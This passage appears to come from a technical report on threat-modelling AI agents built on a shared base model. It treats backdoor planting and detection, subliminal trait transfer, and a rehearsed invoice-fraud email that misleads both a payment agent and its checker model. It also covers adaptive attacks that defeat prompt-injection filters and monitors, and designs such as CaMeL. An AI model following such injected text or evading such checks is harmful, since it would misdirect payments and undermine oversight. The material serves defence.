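The reason is easiest to see in a simplified case. Let both models start from the same weights, and let training move the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. For an input $x$, the teacher's outputs then shift by about $J_x\Delta_T$, where $J_x$ records how much each output depends on each weight. A student that takes one small step towards copying those outputs changes its own weights by $\Delta_S$:

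$$\Delta_S = \eta \sum_x J_x^{\top} J_x \Delta_T \quad\text{so}\quad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta \sum_x \lVert J_x \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, its outputs depend on its weights in a different way, and this guarantee no longer holds.

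The guarantee covers only one small step and doesn't specify the size of the effect. It also assumes that training changed the teacher's weights, whereas the wolf-loving teacher's preference came only from a system prompt. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of an adapter, although training all the weights most closely matches the simplified case. The argument explains why a trait can pass between related models, but it doesn't reliably predict when this will happen.

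The effect was fragile in other ways too. It faded when the adapter was very small or very large, and Llama 3.1 didn't show it. It also depended on the system prompt. A student trained and tested with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers, but in only 0.9% when tested with Qwen's usual prompt instead.

Subliminal learning is a possible but so far unreliable way to plant a hidden behaviour. Products usually have their own system prompts, so a trait learned under one prompt may never appear in use, although an attacker might use that prompt as a trigger. Subliminal learning is separate from the shared jailbreak weaknesses that Angell and colleagues found after distillation between different model families.

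### Looking for a hidden backdoor

A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by chance, so Microsoft's researchers built a scanner that tries to extract it from the model. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) explains that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so a tester can often get them to repeat some. The scanner searches the output for suspicious phrases, feeds each one back to the model, and then ranks the candidates. When a phrase is a real trigger, the model's attention tends to concentrate on it and the output tends to become much less random, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026).

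AI News reports that the scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all of six models backdoored to write insecure code. The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase and always produces the same output.

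Triggers based on meaning are harder to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers built a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Of 512 text samples the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the tester already knows the harmful action and only has to find its trigger. Their methods recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

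Defenders can also try to detect a backdoor when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers trained on models' internal states, without information about the trigger, have distinguished harmful responses from normal ones almost perfectly in models built like those in *Sleeper Agents*. But an attacker who knew about such a classifier could train a backdoor to evade it, and the classifier may not work on other model families.

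Most of these methods need the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on a closed model, however many products depend on it. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore especially weak evidence that closed models are free of backdoors.

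## Writing a threat model for a system on a shared base model

Suppose the purchasing firm now wants an agent to pay its suppliers. It downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on two years of invoices and the payments its clerks made for them. This payment agent reads email to the accounts department, finds the matching purchase order and drafts a payment. A second model, the checker, reads each draft along with the email behind it, and either approves the draft or refers it to a clerk. To save money, the firm uses the same base model for the checker, without fine-tuning and with a separate system prompt. Every night, payment software pays approved drafts of up to $10,000 each. A clerk has to release anything larger.

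In this invented case, the firm starts with a short threat model. Without considering the base model, the firm rates fraud as unlikely because it has only 80 employees and pays modest sums, and it expects the checker to catch most of what the agent misses.

### Assets and attackers

The money in the bank account is the obvious asset. The supplier file, which holds each supplier's bank details, is worth at least as much, because anyone who changes an entry receives all later payments to that supplier. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add some less familiar goals to the usual security goals. One is accountability, which includes being able to audit an action and work out who was responsible, so the payment log is also an asset. Another is *agency control*, which means that a model can't go beyond what its user intended or the organisation allows.

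The firm also depends on the base model's resistance to misleading text, which it doesn't own. This resistance belongs on the list because it can weaken suddenly. If someone publishes an attack on the base model, the firm's system may become easier to steal from even though nothing in it has changed.

An ordinary list of attackers would include a dishonest supplier, a thief who has taken over a supplier's mailbox, a dishonest employee, and anyone who might have tampered with the model before the firm downloaded it. Using a shared base model adds another attacker, a thief who has never heard of the firm but writes an email that works on payment agents built on that model and sends it to thousands of accounts departments.

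*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), a paper from the security company NCC Group, recommends including the models in the list as well. Its method, Models-As-Threat-Actors (MATA), requires no assumptions about a model's motives. The main rule, which matches the one from the NCSC's David C, is that a model should have no access that the sender of its text lacks. A model can be an asset, a control and a threat actor in the same diagram. The firm had listed its checker only as a control, but the checker reads the thief's email too, so it should also be listed as a threat actor.

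### Inputs, tools and trust boundaries

Email is the obvious untrusted input, but some of the firm's own records also contain outside text, such as the item descriptions that clerks copied from suppliers' offers into purchase orders. The agent also keeps a short note on each supplier and reads it the next time that supplier writes. A harmless-looking email in May can therefore cause the agent to save a false note that helps a fraudulent invoice get past it in June.

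*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a very similar fraud. An assistant tells a finance worker that it has checked a supplier payment against policy and that the payment is safe. A poisoned memory entry has influenced the check, and the worker approves the payment. Sotiropoulos helps lead the work on agents at OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks.

The firm meant to give the agent four tools, for searching purchase orders, reading the supplier file, writing notes and drafting payments. When the team lists what the agent can actually do, it finds that the agent logs in to the accounts system as a clerk, so the agent can also edit the supplier file. In a comparable example from Sotiropoulos, a coding assistant's powerful access token leaks to a second, less privileged agent. An attacker who can send requests to the second agent can then delete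 a private code repository.

The "lethal trifecta", a popular test for dangerous agents, would miss the worst threat here, which is the theft of money. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) explains the term, the developer Simon Willison's name for an agent that has access to sensitive data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The article advises removing at least one of these, and says not to let a language model read email at all. The payment agent can't follow the advice about email. More importantly, the trifecta describes data theft. Stealing money takes only untrusted content and a tool that moves money, so an agent with no secrets to leak could still pay the wrong account.

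The data crosses four trust boundaries each night:

- an email enters the agent's prompt;
- the agent's output becomes a draft payment;
- the draft and the email enter the checker's prompt;
- an approved draft goes to the bank.

The firm's first diagram put the checker in a trusted zone, because it receives material only from the firm's own agent. That was a mistake, since the material includes the original email and an explanation the agent wrote after reading it.

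A fifth crossing happened only once, when the firm downloaded the base model, so a diagram of the nightly routine wouldn't show it. The *Model* entry in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers this case. An attacker compromises a model file, either with ordinary malware or through the model itself, before a victim downloads it and tunes it on a smaller private dataset.

### From one email to a payment

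A thief has taken over the mailbox of a timber merchant that the firm owes $9,400. The thief replies in an existing email thread, attaches the genuine invoice, gives a new bank account and claims the firm's finance department has already confirmed the change by phone.

The mail filter checks whether the message came from the supplier's mail system. It did, so the message passes. The firm had assumed that email from a supplier's address comes from the supplier, and this assumption fails whether a clerk or a model reads the message.

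Next, the agent reads the email. The firm assumes the agent won't accept the claim about the finance department, and has some evidence for this, because the agent rejected all 200 fraudulent emails the firm tried before launch. But the thief tried many wordings on a private copy of the base model and sent the one that worked best.

nccdavid calls this *offline environment replication* and compares it to practising on a copy of an open-source software stack. If a product uses a public model unchanged, an attacker who knows or guesses its prompt, data format and random seed can often reproduce its responses exactly. The payment agent has had further training, so the thief's copy only approximates it, but many of the attacks in Tan and colleagues' experiments survived fine-tuning.

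The agent then looks for a matching purchase order and finds one, because the order, the goods and the amount are all genuine. Only the bank account is false, so better matching software wouldn't help. The firm had assumed that a valid order meant a safe payment.

The agent fills in every field of the draft and can copy the account number from the email, although the firm assumes that the number comes from the supplier file. With the clerk's login, the agent could also update the supplier file first, so that a later comparison of the draft with the file would find no difference.

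The checker, which the firm uses to catch fraud, is supposed to fail independently of the agent, but it reads the same false claim and runs on the same base model. Because the firm didn't fine-tune the checker, the thief can rehearse against it more accurately than against the agent. The thief's copy mainly lacks the checker's system prompt.

The payment software sends the money because $9,400 is under the $10,000 limit. That limit applies to each payment, and a false entry in the supplier file would redirect every later payment, so the firm could lose more than the $10,000 it had assumed was the maximum.

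Finally, the firm assumes that somebody would notice the fraud. But the agent wrote in the log that the finance department had confirmed the new account. The merchant will eventually ask for its money, but probably by email, and the thief controls its mailbox. The fraud might not come out until someone phones a month later.

Of all these assumptions, only the ones about the agent and the checker depend directly on the base model, and an attacker can defeat both with one email tested in advance. The firm can stop this particular theft without improving either model by having the payment software take the account number from the supplier file and ignore whatever the agent writes. Only a clerk who has phoned the supplier on a known number should be able to change the file.

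### How much credit to give the checker

Everything known about the agent and the checker suggests that their failures are related. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, for example, jailbreaks worked almost equally well on models from the same pretraining run. But the firm's first threat model treated the checker's failures as independent of the agent's.

To show that the checker adds protection, the firm should collect emails that have already misled the agent, including some prepared on the base model, and count how many also get past the checker. The checker has to receive them as it would in service, with the agent's draft and explanation attached. A small sample leaves the miss rate uncertain. Even if the checker stops all 40 emails in a sample, it could still miss about 7% of such emails ($0.93^{40} \approx 0.05$).

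nccdavid doubts that any such checker can be a main defence, whatever model it runs on. The paper says that "watchdog models" and similar controls raise many false alarms, and that determined attackers can get past them. It offers no measurements, and it dates from early 2024, so current checkers may do better. Its advice on testing has aged well. It recommends giving penetration testers the system's architecture, prompts and data formats, because guessing them from outside wastes time. In this case, the testers should also practise on the base model, as the thief can.

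Until the firm has results like these, its threat model should assume that the checker doesn't reduce the risk. That may be too pessimistic, but it keeps the firm from raising the $10,000 limit because of a safeguard nobody has tested.

### How likely an attack is

As the break-even calculation showed, an attacker can spread the cost of finding an attack over every product on which it works. The attacker's incentive therefore depends on what all those products can pay out together, and hardly at all on the firm's size. The firm thought that nobody would spend months preparing to steal $9,400, which would be reasonable if its agent were unique.

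The firm should try to estimate how many products on the same base model read messages from strangers and can move money or change accounts. Counting every product on the base would overstate the danger. A tool that summarises meetings may share the payment agent's weights, but it can't send anyone money, and a different harness can stop an attack from working. The firm won't find an exact number, but it can watch for changes. If a large accounting company launches a payment agent on the same model, the firm's risk probably rises that day, and its threat model needs review.

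Public incident counts are a poor substitute for such an estimate. For the 2026 edition of its Top 10 list for language-model applications, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' judgement against real incidents for the first time. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the records came from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of 7,714 had enough detail to classify. The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote by practitioners counted for the rest. The practitioners put prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had used incidents alone.

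OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work so hard on prompt injection that fewer clean exploits reach the databases. That may be part of the reason, but the theft from the timber merchant's account wouldn't appear in a vulnerability database either. The firm would report it to the bank as invoice fraud, if it noticed, and might never learn that a misled model was involved. A low count could result from successful defence or from unrecorded attacks, so it doesn't show that attacks are rare.

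The same comparison identifies misinformation as another threat for the firm to consider. Practitioners voted it near the bottom of the list, but it ranked near the top based on incidents. When a model's answer triggers a tool, a confident mistake leads to a wrong action. For example, the payment agent could send $9,400 to the wrong account even if no one is trying to steal it.

### Finding out which base model a product uses

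An attacker may be able to identify the firm's base model even if the firm keeps it secret in the hope of making rehearsal harder. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Family* describes two general ways to do this. An attacker can look for the information in documentation, or send the system carefully chosen inputs and compare its responses with those of known models.

An attacker can often identify a system's base model from documents such as a product page, a licence notice or an engineer's conference talk. An older copy of ATLAS, kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, suggests looking for research papers by the victim's employees. It notes that organisations often train open-source architectures on their own data, and that knowing the architecture helps an attacker build a more realistic stand-in for the victim's model.

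Comparing responses works less well on the payment agent than on a chatbot, because suppliers rarely see what it writes. They do see whether it pays or queries an invoice. nccdavid describes *oracle attacks*, in which a system gives only one of two responses and an attacker learns a hidden fact by making the response depend on it. Three reliable yes-or-no answers could in principle distinguish eight candidate models ($2^3 = 8$). Real answers are noisy, so an attacker would need many more, and a string of odd invoices might make a clerk suspicious.

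An attacker can also guess the base model, and a wrong guess leads to little more than some unanswered emails. Alibaba's Qwen family is a good first guess because so many new models descend from it. The attacker would still have to find the right member of the family, but could prepare an attack on several at once.

Keeping the base model secret offers some protection against unskilled attackers, but Tan and colleagues' guided attack often worked even when prepared on an unrelated model. If the secret leaks, replacing the base model takes weeks of work, unlike changing a password.

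The 2026 OWASP list tells designers to assume that outsiders can discover everything in a model's hidden context, including system prompts, tool descriptions and retrieved policies. The same assumption makes sense for the name of the base model. Hiding the name also prevents customers from knowing which of their suppliers depend on the same model, as the Cursor case showed. The firm could leave the name off its website but give it to its insurer and business customers.

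### What the main methods would have caught

Existing methods would have caught most of the firm's mistakes. STRIDE works well at each trust boundary. It would have led the team to ask about spoofing when the email arrives, tampering when the agent fills in the account number, repudiation when the log contains only what the agent reported, and elevation of privilege when the agent logs in as a clerk. But none of its six headings prompts a team to ask who else depends on the same component.

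OWASP publishes two current lists. According to Invicti, one covers models used as components of an application, and the other covers models that act, with tools and memory. Both apply to the payment agent. Excessive agency, third on the 2026 component list, describes the clerk's login well. Supply chain, in fourth place, is the nearest entry to a shared base model. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, from the previous edition, warns that attackers can tamper with or poison third-party models. That is a real risk, but the thief in this example needed only an ordinary weakness in a model that nobody had tampered with.

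*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the other list and illustrates most of its entries with real incidents, such as EchoLeak for the hijacking of an agent's goals. One entry, cascading failures, is close to the problem of many products failing together. SC Media reports that its warning signs include rapid spread, even between customers of one service. But a cascade needs a connection between the systems it affects. In Sotiropoulos's example, a detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents respond to its alert by shutting down parts of the network. Three hundred firms whose payment agents receive copies of one email have no such connection, so a team that looks for cascades by following the links between systems will miss the risk of those agents failing together.

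MITRE ATLAS best describes how an attacker prepares. It has entries on identifying the model family and on compromising a model before it is downloaded, and its *Use Pre-Trained Model* entry notes that attackers may practise on a public model instead of the victim's. NIST's taxonomy also discusses attacks that transfer from open-weight models to closed ones.

| Method | What a team examines | What it records about a shared base model | What the team has to add |
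|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | The parts and data flows of one system | Nothing specific | The base model as a dependency, and who else uses it |
| OWASP list for language-model applications | One application | A third-party model may be poisoned or altered | Weaknesses of an unaltered model |
| OWASP list for agentic applications | One agent system and its connections | A fault can spread between connected agents | Failures of unconnected agents with the same base |
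| MITRE ATLAS | An attacker's techniques against a victim | Attackers can identify the family, practise on a public model or compromise a download | The number of possible victims |
| NIST taxonomy | Types of attack and the capabilities they need | Attacks can transfer from open-weight models | The number of possible victims |
| Models-As-Threat-Actors | One application, with its models as possible attackers | Attackers can rehearse on a public copy | Whether the agent and checker fail together |

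ATLAS, NIST and MATA treat a shared base model as a help to the attacker, while OWASP treats it mainly as something an attacker might corrupt. All of these methods consider one system or one victim at a time, although cascading failures are a partial exception. A small firm could reasonably use STRIDE on its system diagram, MATA to decide what its models may do, and ATLAS to think through how an attacker might rehearse an attack. It would still have to ask how many other products would fail to the same attack, and whether its own safeguards would fail too.

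### Three parties and their losses

Suppose the thief sends similar emails to 300 firms whose payment agents run on this base model, and 120 of the firms pay $9,400 each. The losses total about $1.13 million, but nobody involved would naturally add them up.

The developer of the base model loses no money directly. In its own threat model, the main assets are probably the model's behaviour and the company's reputation, and the attackers include people who might poison its training data. It can't see the thefts, because the model runs on other companies' machines. It could also argue, with some justification, that it never told anyone to let the model control a bank account. Its main burden is training and releasing a more resistant version, so it will want to know whether the attack works on the model in general or only on badly designed payment systems.

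Each product builder counts its own loss of $9,400, since it still owes the timber merchant, plus the cost of going back to manual payments while it investigates. A firm this size might accept the risk, which could be sensible if it considers only its own losses. It has little reason to care that 119 others also lost money, except that their reports could have warned it in time.

An insurer cares about the total loss across its clients, but deductibles can hide it. If each policy makes the client bear the first $10,000 of a loss, the insurer pays nothing for any of the 120 thefts and may never hear of them. If the firms had instead set their payment limits at $50,000 and each lost that much, the insurer would receive 120 claims for $40,000, or $4.8 million in total, in roughly the same month. To anticipate this, it would have to ask every applicant which base model and version its agent uses,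 and whether any checker uses the same model.

A regulator would also count losses that don't appear on insurance claims. If all 300 firms switch off their payment agents in the same week, thousands of suppliers may wait for money, including suppliers of firms that the thief never robbed. Unlike an insurer, a regulator can't drop a risky client or charge it more, so it has the most reason to want a record of which firms depend on which model, even though no single firm needs one.

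These interests can conflict. If the firm moves its checker to a different base model, it pays for the change and gets most of the benefit. If it moves its agent to a less popular base model, the other firms gain a little from the added variety, but the firm may end up with a less tested model. An insurer might have to offer a lower premium before the firm would consider moving its agent.

### The finished threat model

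The firm's finished threat model covers the product builder's losses.

| Step | Assumption | What the shared base model changes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading the model | Nobody planted a harmful behaviour in it | The agent and the checker would both inherit it | Treat as unverified; limit what both models can do |
| Email arrives | It comes from the supplier | Nothing | Treat every email as untrusted |
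| Agent reads the email | It won't act on false claims | The thief can rehearse on the base model | Assume that the agent may act for the sender |
| Agent matches the order | A valid order means a safe payment | Nothing | Rely on the match for the amount only |
| Agent writes the draft | The account number comes from the supplier file | A rehearsed email can make the agent use another number | Payment software takes the number from the file; only a clerk can change it, after a phone call |
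| Checker reviews the draft | It fails independently of the agent | One email may mislead both, and rehearsal is more exact for the checker | Give it no credit until joint tests show a benefit |
| Software sends the money | The firm can lose at most $10,000 | The thief can reuse a successful email | Add daily limits for each supplier and for the whole firm |
| Firm reviews its payments | Somebody will notice a theft | Other victims may have had the same email, but nobody connects the cases | Log the source of each account number; report thefts to the bank and insurer |
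| Rating the likelihood | The firm is too small to attract an attack | The thief's reward comes from every product the email works on | Review when the base model's use grows or someone publishes an attack |
| Keeping the base model secret | Outsiders can't identify it | A correct guess allows rehearsal | Assume that attackers know it |

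## Containing a misled model and mixing different models

The firm with the payment agent assumed that a well-written email would mislead the agent, and relied on ordinary software to limit the loss. It could also have tried to make the agent harder to mislead. That would be more attractive if it worked, because a model that never obeyed a stranger's text could safely use any tool.

### Trying to stop the attack

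Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user's request, and to give both priority over anything in a document. Firms that build on those models can add *spotlighting*, which marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and *sandwiching*, which repeats the user's request after that text. They can also add a filter, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks whatever looks like an attack.

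Most published defences of this kind stopped nearly every attack in their original tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve of these defences and got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. The original tests had usually replayed a fixed set of known attacks or used a general search program that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using programs that proposed a text, scored the defended system's response and used the score to improve the text. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked by hand.

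| Type of defence | Defences retested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 76–95% for MELON |

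The two kinds of test differ most clearly on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Its fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

Many of the successful attacks presented the attacker's request as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task, so reminding the model of the user's task didn't help. Against models trained to ignore injected commands, the attacks often imitated a system message. The attacks that passed the filters read like routine office policy, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate messages. The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. With this information, the attacking program found texts that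 took effect only in the real run.

These attackers had plenty of computing power, and their search program received each filter's confidence score. Most real attackers lack these advantages. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken at all, and didn't measure the resources needed to break it. If an attack takes a lot of resources, that might protect a single small target, but a popular filter is itself a shared model, so an attack that beats it can be reused against many targets. Of the four filters, only Google's Model Armor is proprietary, so an attacker could practise on copies of the others. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a way to stop unsophisticated attacks using few resources.

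Fixed tests remain common in 2026, including the replayed contest attacks behind some of OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra.

### Making the product unlike its base

Tan and colleagues' defence, PGP-Guard, has the narrower aim of making attacks prepared on a public base model fail against products built from it. Before fine-tuning its copy of the model, the firm uses a secret key to reorder some of the copy's internal units and rescale others. Each change is paired with another that cancels it, such as doubling one set of numbers and halving the set they multiply, so the altered copy gives the same answers as the original.

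This defence cut the success rate of Tan and colleagues' guided attack to 16–34% with little loss of performance. Accuracy on a mathematics test was 29.3% with the defence and 28.3% without it, but the share of programming answers with valid syntax fell by three or four percentage points.

The paper's explanation that the attacker is working with the wrong internal representation seems incomplete. Because the altered model answers every input as the original does, a jailbreak that works on one also works on the other until fine-tuning begins. Reordering units shouldn't change the result of fine-tuning either, because standard training methods treat units the same regardless of position. The protection therefore probably comes from the rescaling, which changes how far each training step moves the model's behaviour. If so, the defence may be less effective against attacks that rely less on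 the base model's details, such as handwritten jailbreaks.

Tan and colleagues tested PGP-Guard only against their own attack and an attacker who guesses keys at random. This attacker made ten guesses for each of three base models, and the best results averaged 29.9%. Each guess took about 12 GPU hours. Tan and colleagues concede that someone who obtained the protected weights could work out an approximate key, so a firm that publishes its fine-tuned model can't rely on this defence.

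### Limiting what a misled model can do

Other designs accept that some attacks will get through. The oldest is *least privilege*, which gives each component only the permissions its job requires. If the email assistant from the three-assistant example can read messages but cannot send them, an injected order to forward the mailbox fails even if the assistant tries to follow it.

Least privilege is harder to apply when one agent has to both read untrusted text and act. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and decides what to do, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends a paper by 11 researchers that collects several similar designs. All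 of them deliberately give up an agent's ability to solve arbitrary tasks.

Human approval can protect the actions that remain dangerous, but only if the person sees something the attacker didn't write. In Sotiropoulos's example, the finance worker relied on the assistant's assurance when approving a payment. An approval screen for payments should show the account number on file beside the one in the draft, and ordinary software should supply both. Frequent requests also weaken approval. If an agent sends 200 requests a day and one in 2,000 is fraudulent, the clerk will typically see one fraudulent request every ten days and may stop reading the requests. Approval is probably more useful for a few large or irreversible actions than for everything an agent does.

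### CaMeL on one request

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, turns Willison's division of labour into working software. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a short example. A user wants to find Bob's email address in a team's chat channel and send him a message about a meeting. The privileged model sees this request and a description of the available tools, but none of the chat. It writes a plan as a small program, which looks roughly like this:

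```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the plan. It fetches the messages and stores them with a tag that records where they came from and who may read them. It passes them to the quarantined model, which has to return an email address and can't call any tool. The interpreter tags the address too, because it came from untrusted text. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tool, the values and their tags against the firm's policies. It can then go ahead, block the action or, as TechSpot reports, ask the user to confirm.

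Suppose an attacker has posted a message in the channel telling AI assistants to forward all private files. The quarantined model may well be misled, but the system won't forward the files, because the plan has no step for doing so and the privileged model never reads the message. The parameterised query protected the database from O'Brien's apostrophe in the same way, because in both systems the software fixes the plan before the untrusted text arrives.

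A false statement can still do harm. If the attacker posts "Bob has a new address" and gives their own, the quarantined model may return it, and the plan will send the message to the wrong person. A policy could forbid messages to any address from an untrusted source, but Bob's real address comes from the same channel and carries the same tag, so the policy would also block the legitimate request. CaMeL can't determine which address is Bob's and can only ensure that someone who might know is asked.

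### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) thought CaMeL ended two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo in the original evaluation, with comparable task performance.

In a later test, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo to systems in which a coordinating agent hands parts of a task to specialised agents. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, compared with 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately.

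The 12.9% comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). Without CaMeL, only 1.5% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score doesn't show it is immune, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt. This objection applies less to CaMeL's own figure, because CaMeL protects the plan by never showing the privileged model the attacker's text, so better wording shouldn't help the attacker.

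All the attacks that still succeeded used a gap between agents, which Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated separately. In their demonstration, a user asks the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One entry in the applicant database contains an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both safely treat the entry as data. The coordinator then puts the summary into its instructions to a third agent, which sends notifications. That agent's privileged model treats everything in those instructions as coming from its user, so it adds a step that emails the data to the attacker.

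Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such system with two or more agents and an untrusted source can fail in this way, even if each agent is safe by itself. Their version of CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a value from a tool. None of the 949 attempted attacks on this version succeeded on any model, although this result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%.

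In tests on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the new version lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Stronger models write plans that anticipate more, so the loss may continue to shrink, but 13 points is still a lot for a firm that wants to automate routine work.

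Most of the failures happened because the privileged model has to plan before it sees any data. An ordinary agent that finds a file missing can look somewhere else, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already includes that step. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the plan continued unchanged. A security measure can therefore introduce hidden failures.

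### Where an attacker can still steer

A fixed plan can contain choices. Suppose an agent's plan is to pay an invoice if the supplier's web page shows that the goods have shipped, and otherwise to ask a clerk. An attacker who controls the page can make the agent pay without adding any step to the plan. *Branch steering* means making an agent take a harmful branch that its plan already allows.

The problem is worst for agents that operate a computer through the screen, because their plans need many branches to handle whatever appears. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extended CaMeL to these agents and showed that an attacker could still steer them with fake buttons. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a benchmark of 101 tasks for this attack. It also presents COBRA, a defence that sets limits in advance on what the agent may do on each branch.

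CaMeLoT addresses a different weakness of CaMeL, which checks each action only when the agent is about to take it. If a firm requires an agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network, CaMeL might detect that the plan lacks an approval step only after a long and expensive analysis. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a diagram of all its possible states and checks every path before anything runs. If a path breaks the rule, the software reports it to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it will reject some safe plans. One of its sample rules bars direct messages to untrusted recipients and would presumably block the plan for Bob.

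CaMeL's interpreter can also contain ordinary bugs. Peters-Gill and colleagues report one in which a value determined by untrusted data keeps its trusted tag, and their own version still has the bug. If thousands of products adopted the same interpreter, they would all share the bug, but programmers could fix it like any other.

### Why limits hold when an exploit is shared

A filter that stops 95% of attacks may stop none of the copies of one attack that somebody has built to pass it. A limit on what an agent can do works differently, because it doesn't depend on whether the model was misled. If attackers compromise $K$ products and no product can lose more than $L$, then

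$$\text{total loss} \le K L$$

In the earlier example of 200 products with a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of $K$ was about 24. Cutting the loss per product from $10,000 to $1,000 therefore reduces the standard deviation of the total loss from about $240,000 to about $24,000. If one attack beats all 200 products, the same cut reduces the total loss from $2 million to $200,000, whatever the correlation.

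Lower limits also discourage attackers. In the earlier break-even example, if limits cut the value of a success from $500 to $50, the attacker would earn an average of $10 per target. Reaching each target also costs $10, so the attacker would never recover the search cost.

These limits do little to protect a product when the main risk is a misleading answer. If the supplier's paragraph misled the contract assistant, CaMeL would keep the plan intact, but the summary would still omit the penalty clause. Limits are also weak when the agent needs to be able to take the harmful action to do its job, as the payment agent needs to be able to pay suppliers.

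### When a second model helps

A firm might try to reduce its dependence on one base model by using two. Whether this helps depends on how it connects them. Suppose Model A and Model B each fall for 10% of attacks. If both must agree before the system acts, an attack has to beat both:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

If the failures are independent, the result is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If Model B falls for 60% of the attacks that beat Model A, it is 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. The picture changes if either model can act alone, because the attacker then needs to beat only one:

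$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

This gives 19% for independent failures and 14% for the correlated ones.

| Share of the attacks that beat A which also beat B | Both must agree | Either can act alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 19% |
| 60% | 6% | 14% |
| 100% (identical failures) | 10% | 10% |

Each row adds up to 20%, so making the models more different moves risk from one arrangement to the other. Using a different base model for the checker than for the agent can improve security. But if a firm gives its sales and purchasing departments different models, each able to spend money, an attack is more likely to succeed against at least one of them.

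An insurer may still welcome the variety. If two firms each use a different one of the models, making the models independent raises the chance of a loss at one or both firms from 14% to 19%, but cuts the chance of a loss at both from 6% to 1%.

Independence between models matters much more when attackers can try repeatedly. If each of 20 unrelated attacks has a 10% chance of beating a single model, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88% ($1 - 0.9^{20}$). Requiring a second model to agree reduces this to 18% if the models fail independently, but only to 71% if the second model falls for 60% of the attacks that beat the first. The 60% figure is plausible because it lies within the range measured for attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition. An attacker who knows about both models can also optimise a text against the pair. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking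 several filters didn't stop their adaptive attacks.

### Evidence against assuming independence

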